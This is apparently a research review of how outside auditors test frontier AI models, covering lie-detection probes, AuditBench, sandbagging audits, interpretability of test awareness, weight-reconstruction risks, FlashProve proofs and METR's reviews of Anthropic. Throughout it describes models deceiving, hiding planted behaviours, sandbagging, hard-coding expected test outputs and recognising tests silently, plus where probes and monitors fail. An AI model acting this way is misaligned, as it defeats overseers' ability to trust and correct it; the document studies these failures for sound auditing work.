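The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection. A system prompt (a hidden instruction at the start of a conversation) told the model to be truthful or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received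 the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

With the text of the reply alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for the Mistral model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma. The layer of activations nearest the output accounted for nearly all the improvement, and more conversations could not fully replace it. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no activations, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. For the Mistral model, however, deeper layers kept adding to the score, and extra conversations could make up for missing activations. A rule about access based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

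The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On this second kind, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Here the score was highest when the probe had only output probabilities, and adding activations lowered it. Beyond about 560 conversations, more data also tended to reduce performance on new lies, even while performance on familiar lies kept rising.

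Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned details specific to the training lies, including traces of the instruction to lie. The probes never received that instruction as text, but it affected the activations. Some of the 0.13 gain may therefore come from detecting the instruction rather than the lie itself. Those traces would be absent in a model that deceives its users without being told to.

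### Lie detectors that read text and lie detectors that read activations

Other comparisons have found a smaller advantage from access to activations. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Avi Parrack, Carlo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim compared monitors that read only text with the same monitors combined with an activation probe. Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for the white-box methods. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the comparison also confirmed that these probes react to features that merely correlate with deception.

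Some methods that need no activations looked promising early on. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that follows a suspected lie with a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the pattern of answers. It was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, yet it also worked on other models and on lies that arose in simulated sales conversations.

At the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put this detector through a harder test, in a version that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They compared it with two activation probes, one developed by Apollo Research and one of their own, which reads the activations after the model answers the question "did you lie?". The fourth detector was a judge, a separate language model that reads the full reasoning trace and the answer. They measured

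balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers cleared) / 2

so guessing again scores 0.5. On lies that a prompt had asked for, the first three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85, and all four did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights.

They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's sex or a tendency to do badly on maths questions in English. On these models, the score for the unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, for Apollo's probe from 0.85 to 0.52, and for the new probe from 0.81 to 0.65. The judge scored 0.82.

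The judge had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning trace clearly showed the hidden belief. The probes also did slightly better than their scores suggest. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its alarm threshold had been set on ordinary text and was wrong for these models. Apollo Research had earlier reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and when they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

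Even 0.82 is far too low when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 82% of lies and wrongly flags 18% of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 82 of the 100 lies and 17,982 honest answers, so only about one in 220 flagged answers would be a lie. An auditor could use such a detector to decide where to look, but not to certify that a model is honest. Cooney and colleagues likewise conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may be useful alongside other methods.

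The judge, the best detector in this test, needed the full reasoning trace but no activations or weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally replace the trace with a summary. If they gave auditors the full traces, the auditors could use the judge without any other access to the model's internals.

### Simple prompts against interpretability

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret in their answers while denying they knew it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's sex. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret using one tool at a time.

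Two of the tools used only text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and the model continues from there. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and its training in secrecy may not extend to that role. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these tools found the encoded instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time.

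Interpretability tools also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. No tool worked well on direct questions about the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain it. In an earlier draft, the interpretability tools had done unrealistically well on the secret-word model because almost all its extra training concerned the secret, which biased its activations. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training.

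In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They made 56 altered versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

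| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, prefilling or user persona sampling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is a second model that writes varied prompts, runs them and gives the agent the results. In raw text completion, the audited model continues a piece of text outside the usual chat format.

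The five white-box tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, where they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent's results worse by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The tools still helped in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed features related to AI governance, followed them up, and succeeded in 8 attempts, compared with 15 when it used prefilling with a helper.

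Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Tools also created false leads, as when models with altered activations confessed to faults they did not have. In other cases the agent misread a good clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might have solved the case with the same tool, so these scores partly reflect the skill of the agent, a small 2025 model.

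White-box methods have done better in other tests. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations achieved the best results so far on three of four auditing tasks. In AuditBench, the same kind of tool was one of the two strongest white-box tools but did worse than the best prompting methods.

Cywiński, Sheshadri and their colleagues call prefilling and user persona sampling black-box methods because both use only text. But a customer with an ordinary chat window cannot write the start of the model's answer or make the model continue the user's message. Auditors need the developer's permission to use these methods, but not access to weights or activations. The results therefore support giving auditors wider query access than customers have.

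### Permission to train the model

Auditors can also ask to train a model as part of the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this helps to catch sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two.

The second team first spent 160 hours working with queries, transcripts and activation probes. It classified one model correctly, wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, and missed one of the sandbaggers. The probes gave the right signal on one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team had trouble judging when to trust them. Given 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

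Training was more useful than this score suggests. When the team trained the models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. Training on different tests, or only training the models not to refuse, did not work. The successful training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so the team could not reliably tell which ones were. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs to know its true ability more than whether it was sandbagging. This result is the best experimental support for letting auditors fine-tune a model, although Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificially locked models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags as part of a plan.

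### Can auditors believe what the tools report?

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Their descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it often recognised a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being tested 16% of the time, although the model never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. An auditor who read only the model's answers would have missed this and might have trusted good behaviour that the model showed because it suspected a test.

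Nobody can check directly what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly by rewriting tests to look more realistic. The measured suspicion fell, as it should. They also investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers. They needed both the activations and the training data to find the cause.

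Some descriptions are false, however. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. An auditor can catch this mistake by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Training for these tools starts with examples in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test on a small Qwen model in which researchers replaced those guesses with implausible statements. The finished tool recovered the activations almost as accurately as before, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The two copies had presumably learned a code in which nonsense carried the information needed to reconstruct the activations. A small reconstruction error therefore does not prove that a description is true. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries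 to confirm them by other methods.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work likely to be useful within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating activations into text was going better, and Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This team can examine the weights and training data of frontier models at any time, so an outside auditor with the same access should not expect better results. A day earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

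The need for white-box tools may still grow, because reasoning traces are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, judges that read traces will miss more, and auditors will depend more on white-box tools, which are not yet reliable.

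### From test models to frontier models

The experiments most strongly support some fairly modest requests for access. Auditors do better with training data, permission to fine-tune, and richer querying, including prefilling and full reasoning traces. Access to activations clearly helps with some tasks, but the gains often disappear when the kind of lie or the training method changes. None of the experiments tested whether a copy of the weights helps an auditor who can already run any analysis on the developer's servers.

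These results might differ for a frontier model with a fault that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A fault that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely, in which case white-box tools would do worse than they did here. But the researchers trained most of these models to conceal their planted faults. A model with an accidental fault might have had no such training, and simple questions might expose it.

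It is also unclear whether some of the test models were lying. A model trained to deny that it knows the user's sex may have learned only to produce the denial, in which case a lie detector would have no lie to find. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

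Much of the evidence comes from one old model, Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024. It was the basis for AuditBench, the sandbagging game and one of Cywiński's three settings, and was one of the four language models that Goyal and colleagues tested. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now ranks Llama 3.3 70B below a Qwen model with 2 billion weights. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were far smaller, with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, so the finding that the first layer helps to expose manipulation may not apply to a network with many more layers.

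The auditors in these games also knew there was probably something to find, and the AuditBench agent had ten guesses. In a real audit, most suspicions will be wrong, and nobody will reveal the answer at the end. The sandbagging game came closest to a real audit because it included models that were not sandbagging, and the auditors did badly in it.

A frontier developer could help settle these doubts by planting a harmless fault in one of its leading models and inviting outside teams to look for it. If some teams had only the training data and others only white-box access, the result would also answer the question that Marks and colleagues left open.

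## Why developers keep secrets, and how access can be given without leaks

To let outsiders look for a fault planted in a leading model, a frontier developer would have to show them information it normally guards. Developers have four main reasons for this secrecy. Published methods could speed up a race to build dangerous systems, criminals could misuse released weights, rivals or foreign states could steal model weights, and competitors could copy expensive work. Each reason applies to different information, and few apply equally to the public, a vetted auditor and a government.

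| Reason | What it justifies keeping from the public | From a vetted auditor | From a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Methods that make models more capable | Almost nothing | The same methods, if the government backs a rival project |
| Misuse | Weights of dangerous models; ways around their safeguards | Unsupervised use of a model without safeguards | The same, for agencies that might use the model to attack |
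| Theft | Weights; security arrangements; training methods | Copies of the weights | Copies of the weights, unless the government protects them as well as the developer does |
| Commercial advantage | Architecture; training methods; mix of training data | Details that the auditor might pass to a rival | Details that officials might pass to a rival |

### The race, and what safety researchers once feared about openness

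Safety researchers were among the first to argue that openness could be dangerous. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what would happen if developers published their code and ideas as soon as they could. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected that everyone would have the same algorithms, so only computing power and data would separate the leader from the rest. More groups would then be close behind the leader when someone was about to build a superintelligent system.

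Suppose making such a system controllable takes six months of extra work once everything else is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place by doing it, perhaps to someone less careful. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable causes the same problem.

The number of close rivals matters too. If each of n rivals would skip the safety work with probability q, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them skips it is

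1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, the formula gives 27% for three rivals and 88% for twenty. Bostrom makes the same point without it, and adds that a larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

He also saw advantages in openness, which makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. It also lets outsiders correct a project's optimism about its safety, which he thought was harder to keep in check than optimism about performance because performance is easier to measure. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help society prepare but might intensify the race. It would also let a government see when to take over a leading project.

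Others in the field disagreed about how much to publish. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that the AI safety community was itself divided and that many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, with Miles Brundage as lead author, suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication and giving access to some systems only through a central licensing scheme. Brundage was working at OpenAI a year later when it held back the full GPT-2. Critics accused the company of hype and complained that academics could not study the model. Supporters replied that researchers needed to get used to weighing risks before publishing, even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless.

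Brundage is now the lead author of the 2026 proposal to let auditors see board minutes and records of computing use. This is consistent with his earlier position, because showing something to an auditor is different from publishing it, and Bostrom had already wanted outsiders to help with safety work and supervise a project's plans. But the emphasis has changed. Bostrom's argument for secrecy depends on the leading developer using its lead to be careful, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does if it hides its safety work along with its methods. The 2026 proposal partly corrects this weakness by calling for access.

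The argument about a race therefore supports keeping training methods from competitors, and so in practice from the public, but not from an auditor, who won't build a competing model. It also gives no reason to hide how a company tests its models or how many people it assigns to safety.

### Misuse of weights and of findings

A company can suspend a customer who asks its model for help with a weapon, but it has no such control over someone who has the model's weights and can remove its refusals. This is the strongest reason not to publish the weights of a model that could help cause mass casualties.

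The argument that secrecy prevents misuse is weaker once other people publish models with the same abilities, as GLM-5.3's rapid progress at exploiting software flaws suggests they soon may. Knowing a model's size or how much computing went into it would also be of little use to a criminal, but information about its safeguards would be much more useful. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and inspect its filters learn how to get past them, and that attackers could use these findings if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. But developers can log what evaluators do and check their backgrounds, which they cannot do with everyone who downloads a published model.

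Developers sometimes keep a finding secret because publishing it would be dangerous. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government about the flaws. According to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026), they will not publish their methods, which gives other organisations time to switch to newer cryptography before attackers learn how to exploit the flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult, and points out that the statement names no affected algorithm.

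### Theft

To steal a model, a thief only has to copy a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and the thief avoids the entire cost of training. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. Roy Rinberg writes on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic has adopted such upload limits, which work because weights are so large. The time needed to get a file of S bytes out at r bytes per second is

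t = S / r

Copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes at a billion bytes a second, but over 11 days at a million bytes a second. The slower rate gives security staff much longer to notice the transfer. It is still fast enough to carry about 250,000 tokens of ordinary text every second.

This defence would not protect a copy of the weights that an auditor kept elsewhere. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason not to hand over the weights, but it is not a good reason to refuse to run an auditor's analysis on the developer's own servers.

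Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that AI companies have accused rivals of distillation campaigns this year. Full reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation because they show the steps as well as the result, so developers have a legitimate reason to hide them from customers. But four companies showed METR their models' full traces for its risk report, so the risk of distillation need not prevent evaluators from getting access.

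### Commercial advantage

Companies invest in research partly because they expect to profit from the results. Bostrom connects this to a tradition in economics that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter. If competitors can use a new idea immediately, its inventor may never recover the cost, and companies will spend less on research. For a frontier developer, the valuable ideas include the architecture, the training method and the mix of data.

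Bostrom also gives reasons companies might invest anyway. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing. Companies that let researchers publish can hire good researchers more easily. A company may also own something that a published idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when a new technique lets it reach more of its ore. For a frontier developer, this might be a large supply of chips. Bostrom could not say in general whether a rule requiring more openness would speed up or slow down progress. If it slowed progress, people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome such a rule.

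An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who examine several companies' models could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

Companies may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit could expose poor performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, and so damage the company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Auditors are there to find these problems. Both motives can apply to training data, because a competitor could copy the selection and a copyright owner could sue over it. An outsider who is told only that the data are confidential cannot know which risk worries the company.

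### Running an analysis without seeing the weights

Casper and colleagues argue that developers can give deep access with about the same risk of leaks as they already accept from common practices. One method is a research interface. The auditor submits a program, and the developer's servers run it on the real model and send back the result. For instance, the program might record the activations in one layer while the model answers 1,000 questions, then train a probe on those activations. If the interface accepts any program, the auditor effectively has white-box access. OpenAI already offers a narrow version of this by letting customers fine-tune some of its models without downloading them.

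The developer then has to decide which results may leave its servers. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a few of the weights would probably be safe, whereas some results that contain no weights could be enough to reconstruct them. Consider a single layer before it applies its simple function:

y = Wx + b

Suppose one analysis returns the activations x that enter the layer and another returns y. Neither reveals W or b directly, but together they let an auditor calculate both. Each number in y depends on d unknown weights and one unknown entry of b, where d is the number of activations in x. Every token the model reads supplies another equation for these d + 1 unknowns, so the auditor can solve for them after d + 1 sufficiently different tokens. If d is 10,000, that takes about 15 pages of text, or somewhat more because computers round their numbers. An auditor who did this for every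 layer could rebuild most of the model.

Output probabilities can leak information too. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to recover essentially the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The last layer turns d activations into perhaps 100,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The lists of scores can therefore differ in only d independent ways, no matter how many an attacker collects. Counting these ways reveals d, the network's width, which OpenAI had not published.

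A developer can prevent such attacks by rounding results, limiting how many it returns, or refusing certain combinations. But it could use the same restrictions to block an analysis that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process in which the developer can object to particular requests and a judge rules on the objections. The judge would need to be independent, because otherwise the auditor could run only the analyses that the developer does not mind.

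Two other problems are harder to solve with rules. The developer can read every program it runs, so it learns what the auditor is looking for and could train the model to pass the audit. The auditor also has to trust the developer to run the program on the right model.

### Practising on a substitute

Designing an analysis takes many attempts, and each attempt on the real model produces results that could reveal secrets. Developers could instead give auditors a mock model and mock data that have the same format as the real ones but contain no secrets. Auditors develop the analysis with complete access to the mock versions, then send the finished program to the developer, which runs it on the real model or data and returns the result.

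This should work well for searching training data. An auditor could write a program that counts the documents mentioning both reward models and chocolate, test it on invented documents, and then receive only the count for the real data. The developer would still have to check that the program doesn't copy the documents into its output.

A mock model is less suitable for interpretability. A probe trained on its activations will usually fail on the real model, because the same positions in the list of activations carry different information. The program therefore has to train a new probe on the real model, and if that goes wrong, the auditor may have too little information to find out why. A mock model also won't contain faults that nobody has thought of, so the auditor can't use it to practise finding them.

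### Secure rooms and professional rules

Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, where they could inspect the weights and activations directly, change their analysis as they went, and leave without a copy. Casper and colleagues think this would be more flexible than a research interface and make it less likely that anyone reconstructs the model. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, such as background checks, escorts, rooms for reading documents, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file an auditor opens.

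The main disadvantages are cost and dependence on the host. The auditors have to travel, and the company needs staff to supervise them, run the systems and answer questions. The company can also watch them work, and may learn as much about their methods as it would through a research interface. A room without a network connection prevents auditors from copying weights over the internet, but they will still remember a training method they read about. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without outside laws to back them up, companies could make visiting auditors follow the rules as reliably as employees do.

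One precedent for giving auditors access is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities. The comparison supports the claim that outsiders can inspect a very sensitive site without giving away its secrets. But nuclear inspectors work under international agreements, and a government that turns them away risks a diplomatic crisis. A frontier developer that invites auditors voluntarily can usually end the arrangement without breaking any law.

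Financial auditing has rules that bind the auditors themselves. Accounting firms train their staff in confidentiality and require it by contract. A separate agreement sets out what the firm will examine and how it will handle the client's information. American law adds rules on independence, and regulators can punish auditors who use what they learn for personal gain. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a firm may not sell certain other services to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must hand the client over to a colleague after five years.

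AI evaluators could adopt most of this, but some rules would be hard to apply in such a small field. If nobody could audit one frontier developer after working with another, there might soon be no qualified auditors left. Contracts also deter only those who sign them and fear the penalty. A lawsuit might compensate a company for a leaked business plan, but it would not bring back weights that someone had posted online. So contracts can protect documents and test results fairly well, but the weights need technical barriers too. The contracts also need limits, because a clause that protects a training method could also keep a bad finding from the public.

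### Evaluators as targets

Hackers have reason to attack anyone who has special access to frontier models. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was meant to require a login. A fault in the application, much of which AI had written, silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, a password that lets a program use a developer's models.

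Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and often produce error messages. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have let a skilled visitor read unpublished data in its database. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but METR had accidentally included some output from sensitive ones. The attackers briefly tested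 that part of the site but, as far as METR can tell, did not find the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported it.

METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The researcher whose key the attacker stole had no access to such information, because METR separates work on public models from work on unreleased models and company secrets. But in May, this separation had failed for some data. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public website onto separate systems.

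Developers can reasonably cite these incidents as a reason not to send their weights to evaluators, even careful ones. But in March METR could stop the theft by replacing the key once it had found the compromised server. If weights had been stolen, METR would have had no way to stop the thief from using them. The incidents therefore support giving evaluators remote access more than they support refusing access altogether.

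### Proving which model gave an answer

An auditor with remote access still cannot confirm which model is running on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a partial solution, an open-source prototype called FlashProve. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer.

FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers that went into it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total, 5. Anyone can check the proof that the program ran and gave 5, but they cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In FlashProve, the private numbers are the model's weights.

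Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes two phases. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights W:

F = commit(W)

Nobody can feasibly work out W from F, or find different weights with the same fingerprint. Later, for a prompt x and an answer a, the developer produces a proof π of the following statement:

there are weights W such that commit(W) = F and the model with weights W answers x with a

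An auditor who has F, x, a and π can check the proof without seeing W.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers A and B, each with n rows and n columns, gives C. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

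This takes about 3n² steps. It almost always detects a wrong C if the random numbers come from a large enough range. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate checks of this kind and also hide the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a single Nvidia H100 chip took about 39 minutes to make the fingerprint, which covers roughly 16 million requests. The chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

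Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. This is far too expensive for every customer's request, but an audit needs fewer proofs. For 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each, one chip would need

10,000 · 1,024 / 110 ≈ 93,000 seconds

or about 26 hours. The proofs would take up 188 gigabytes, and one computer could check them in about two days. The price may fall further. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how researchers have been narrowing the gap between proving an answer and producing it over the last two years.

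FlashProve ties each answer to its prompt, so proofs like these would expose the swapped responses that Goyal and colleagues' probes detected poorly. An evaluator could also confirm that customers get the model it tested, as long as the developer uses the same public fingerprint for the evaluator and the customers and supplies proofs for a sample of the customers' answers.

The prototype cannot do this for a commercial model yet. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) reports that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, uses a version of the model that runs on whole-number arithmetic, and covers only answers in which the model always picks the most likely token. Commercial models can read much longer texts and usually choose tokens partly at random. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the protocol it verified by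 computer and the code that runs all match.

Even a perfect version would prove only where an answer came from. It would not show that the answer is true, that the developer trained the model responsibly, or that the model would behave well on a different prompt. A model with a hidden backdoor could have a valid fingerprint and produce valid proofs. A developer could also prove the origin of every answer from its public model while using a more dangerous model internally.

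Similar proofs might eventually cover an auditor's own analysis. The developer would run the auditor's probe, such as a lie detector, on the fingerprinted model and prove the result without revealing weights or activations. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs as a possible route to deeper access, but think they must become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them at scale. The auditor would also need a reliable probe, because the proof would only show that the developer ran it correctly.

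## Evaluators inside the companies and the dispute over what they may publish

Cryptographic proofs may one day let an auditor test a model without seeing the developer's secrets. In the meantime, Anthropic has shown some of its secrets to METR. METR learns a great deal this way, but its agreements with Anthropic limit what it may publish. By the autumn of 2026, evaluators and companies were arguing more about what evaluators may publish than about what they may see.

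### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, a pilot from the summer of 2025, dealt with sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions the models might take on their own that could contribute to a later disaster, such as poisoning their successors' training data. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critique of it by one of its own teams, samples from its alignment tests, and interviews with key employees. METR also wrote a checklist of assumptions that its verdict would depend on. Anthropic filled it in, but METR could not publish the answers.

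Anthropic also gave METR the planned public version and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR considered what kind of information Anthropic removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, and whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's. It also checked whether any cut affected a point on which it disagreed with the report. The cuts were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that Anthropic had good reasons to withhold these details and that publishing them would do little for safety.

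Two of the hidden details mattered to METR's own conclusion: an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report at least mentioned that Anthropic had shared this information. A careful reader therefore knew roughly what was missing, and that an outsider had seen it and found the cuts reasonable.

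The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final one listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. But the public therefore read a milder review than the one METR first wrote. METR (2026) avoided this problem in its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the version it had received in February and another of Anthropic's revision, and recommended the first to readers. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

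METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

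This time, Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report nonetheless relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how much a company has withheld, because the company can also summarise evidence in a sentence without marking that anything is missing.

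Anthropic also had power over METR's texts. In September, METR (2026) explained that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final wording. METR had based the assessment mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, was subject to older terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), these allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

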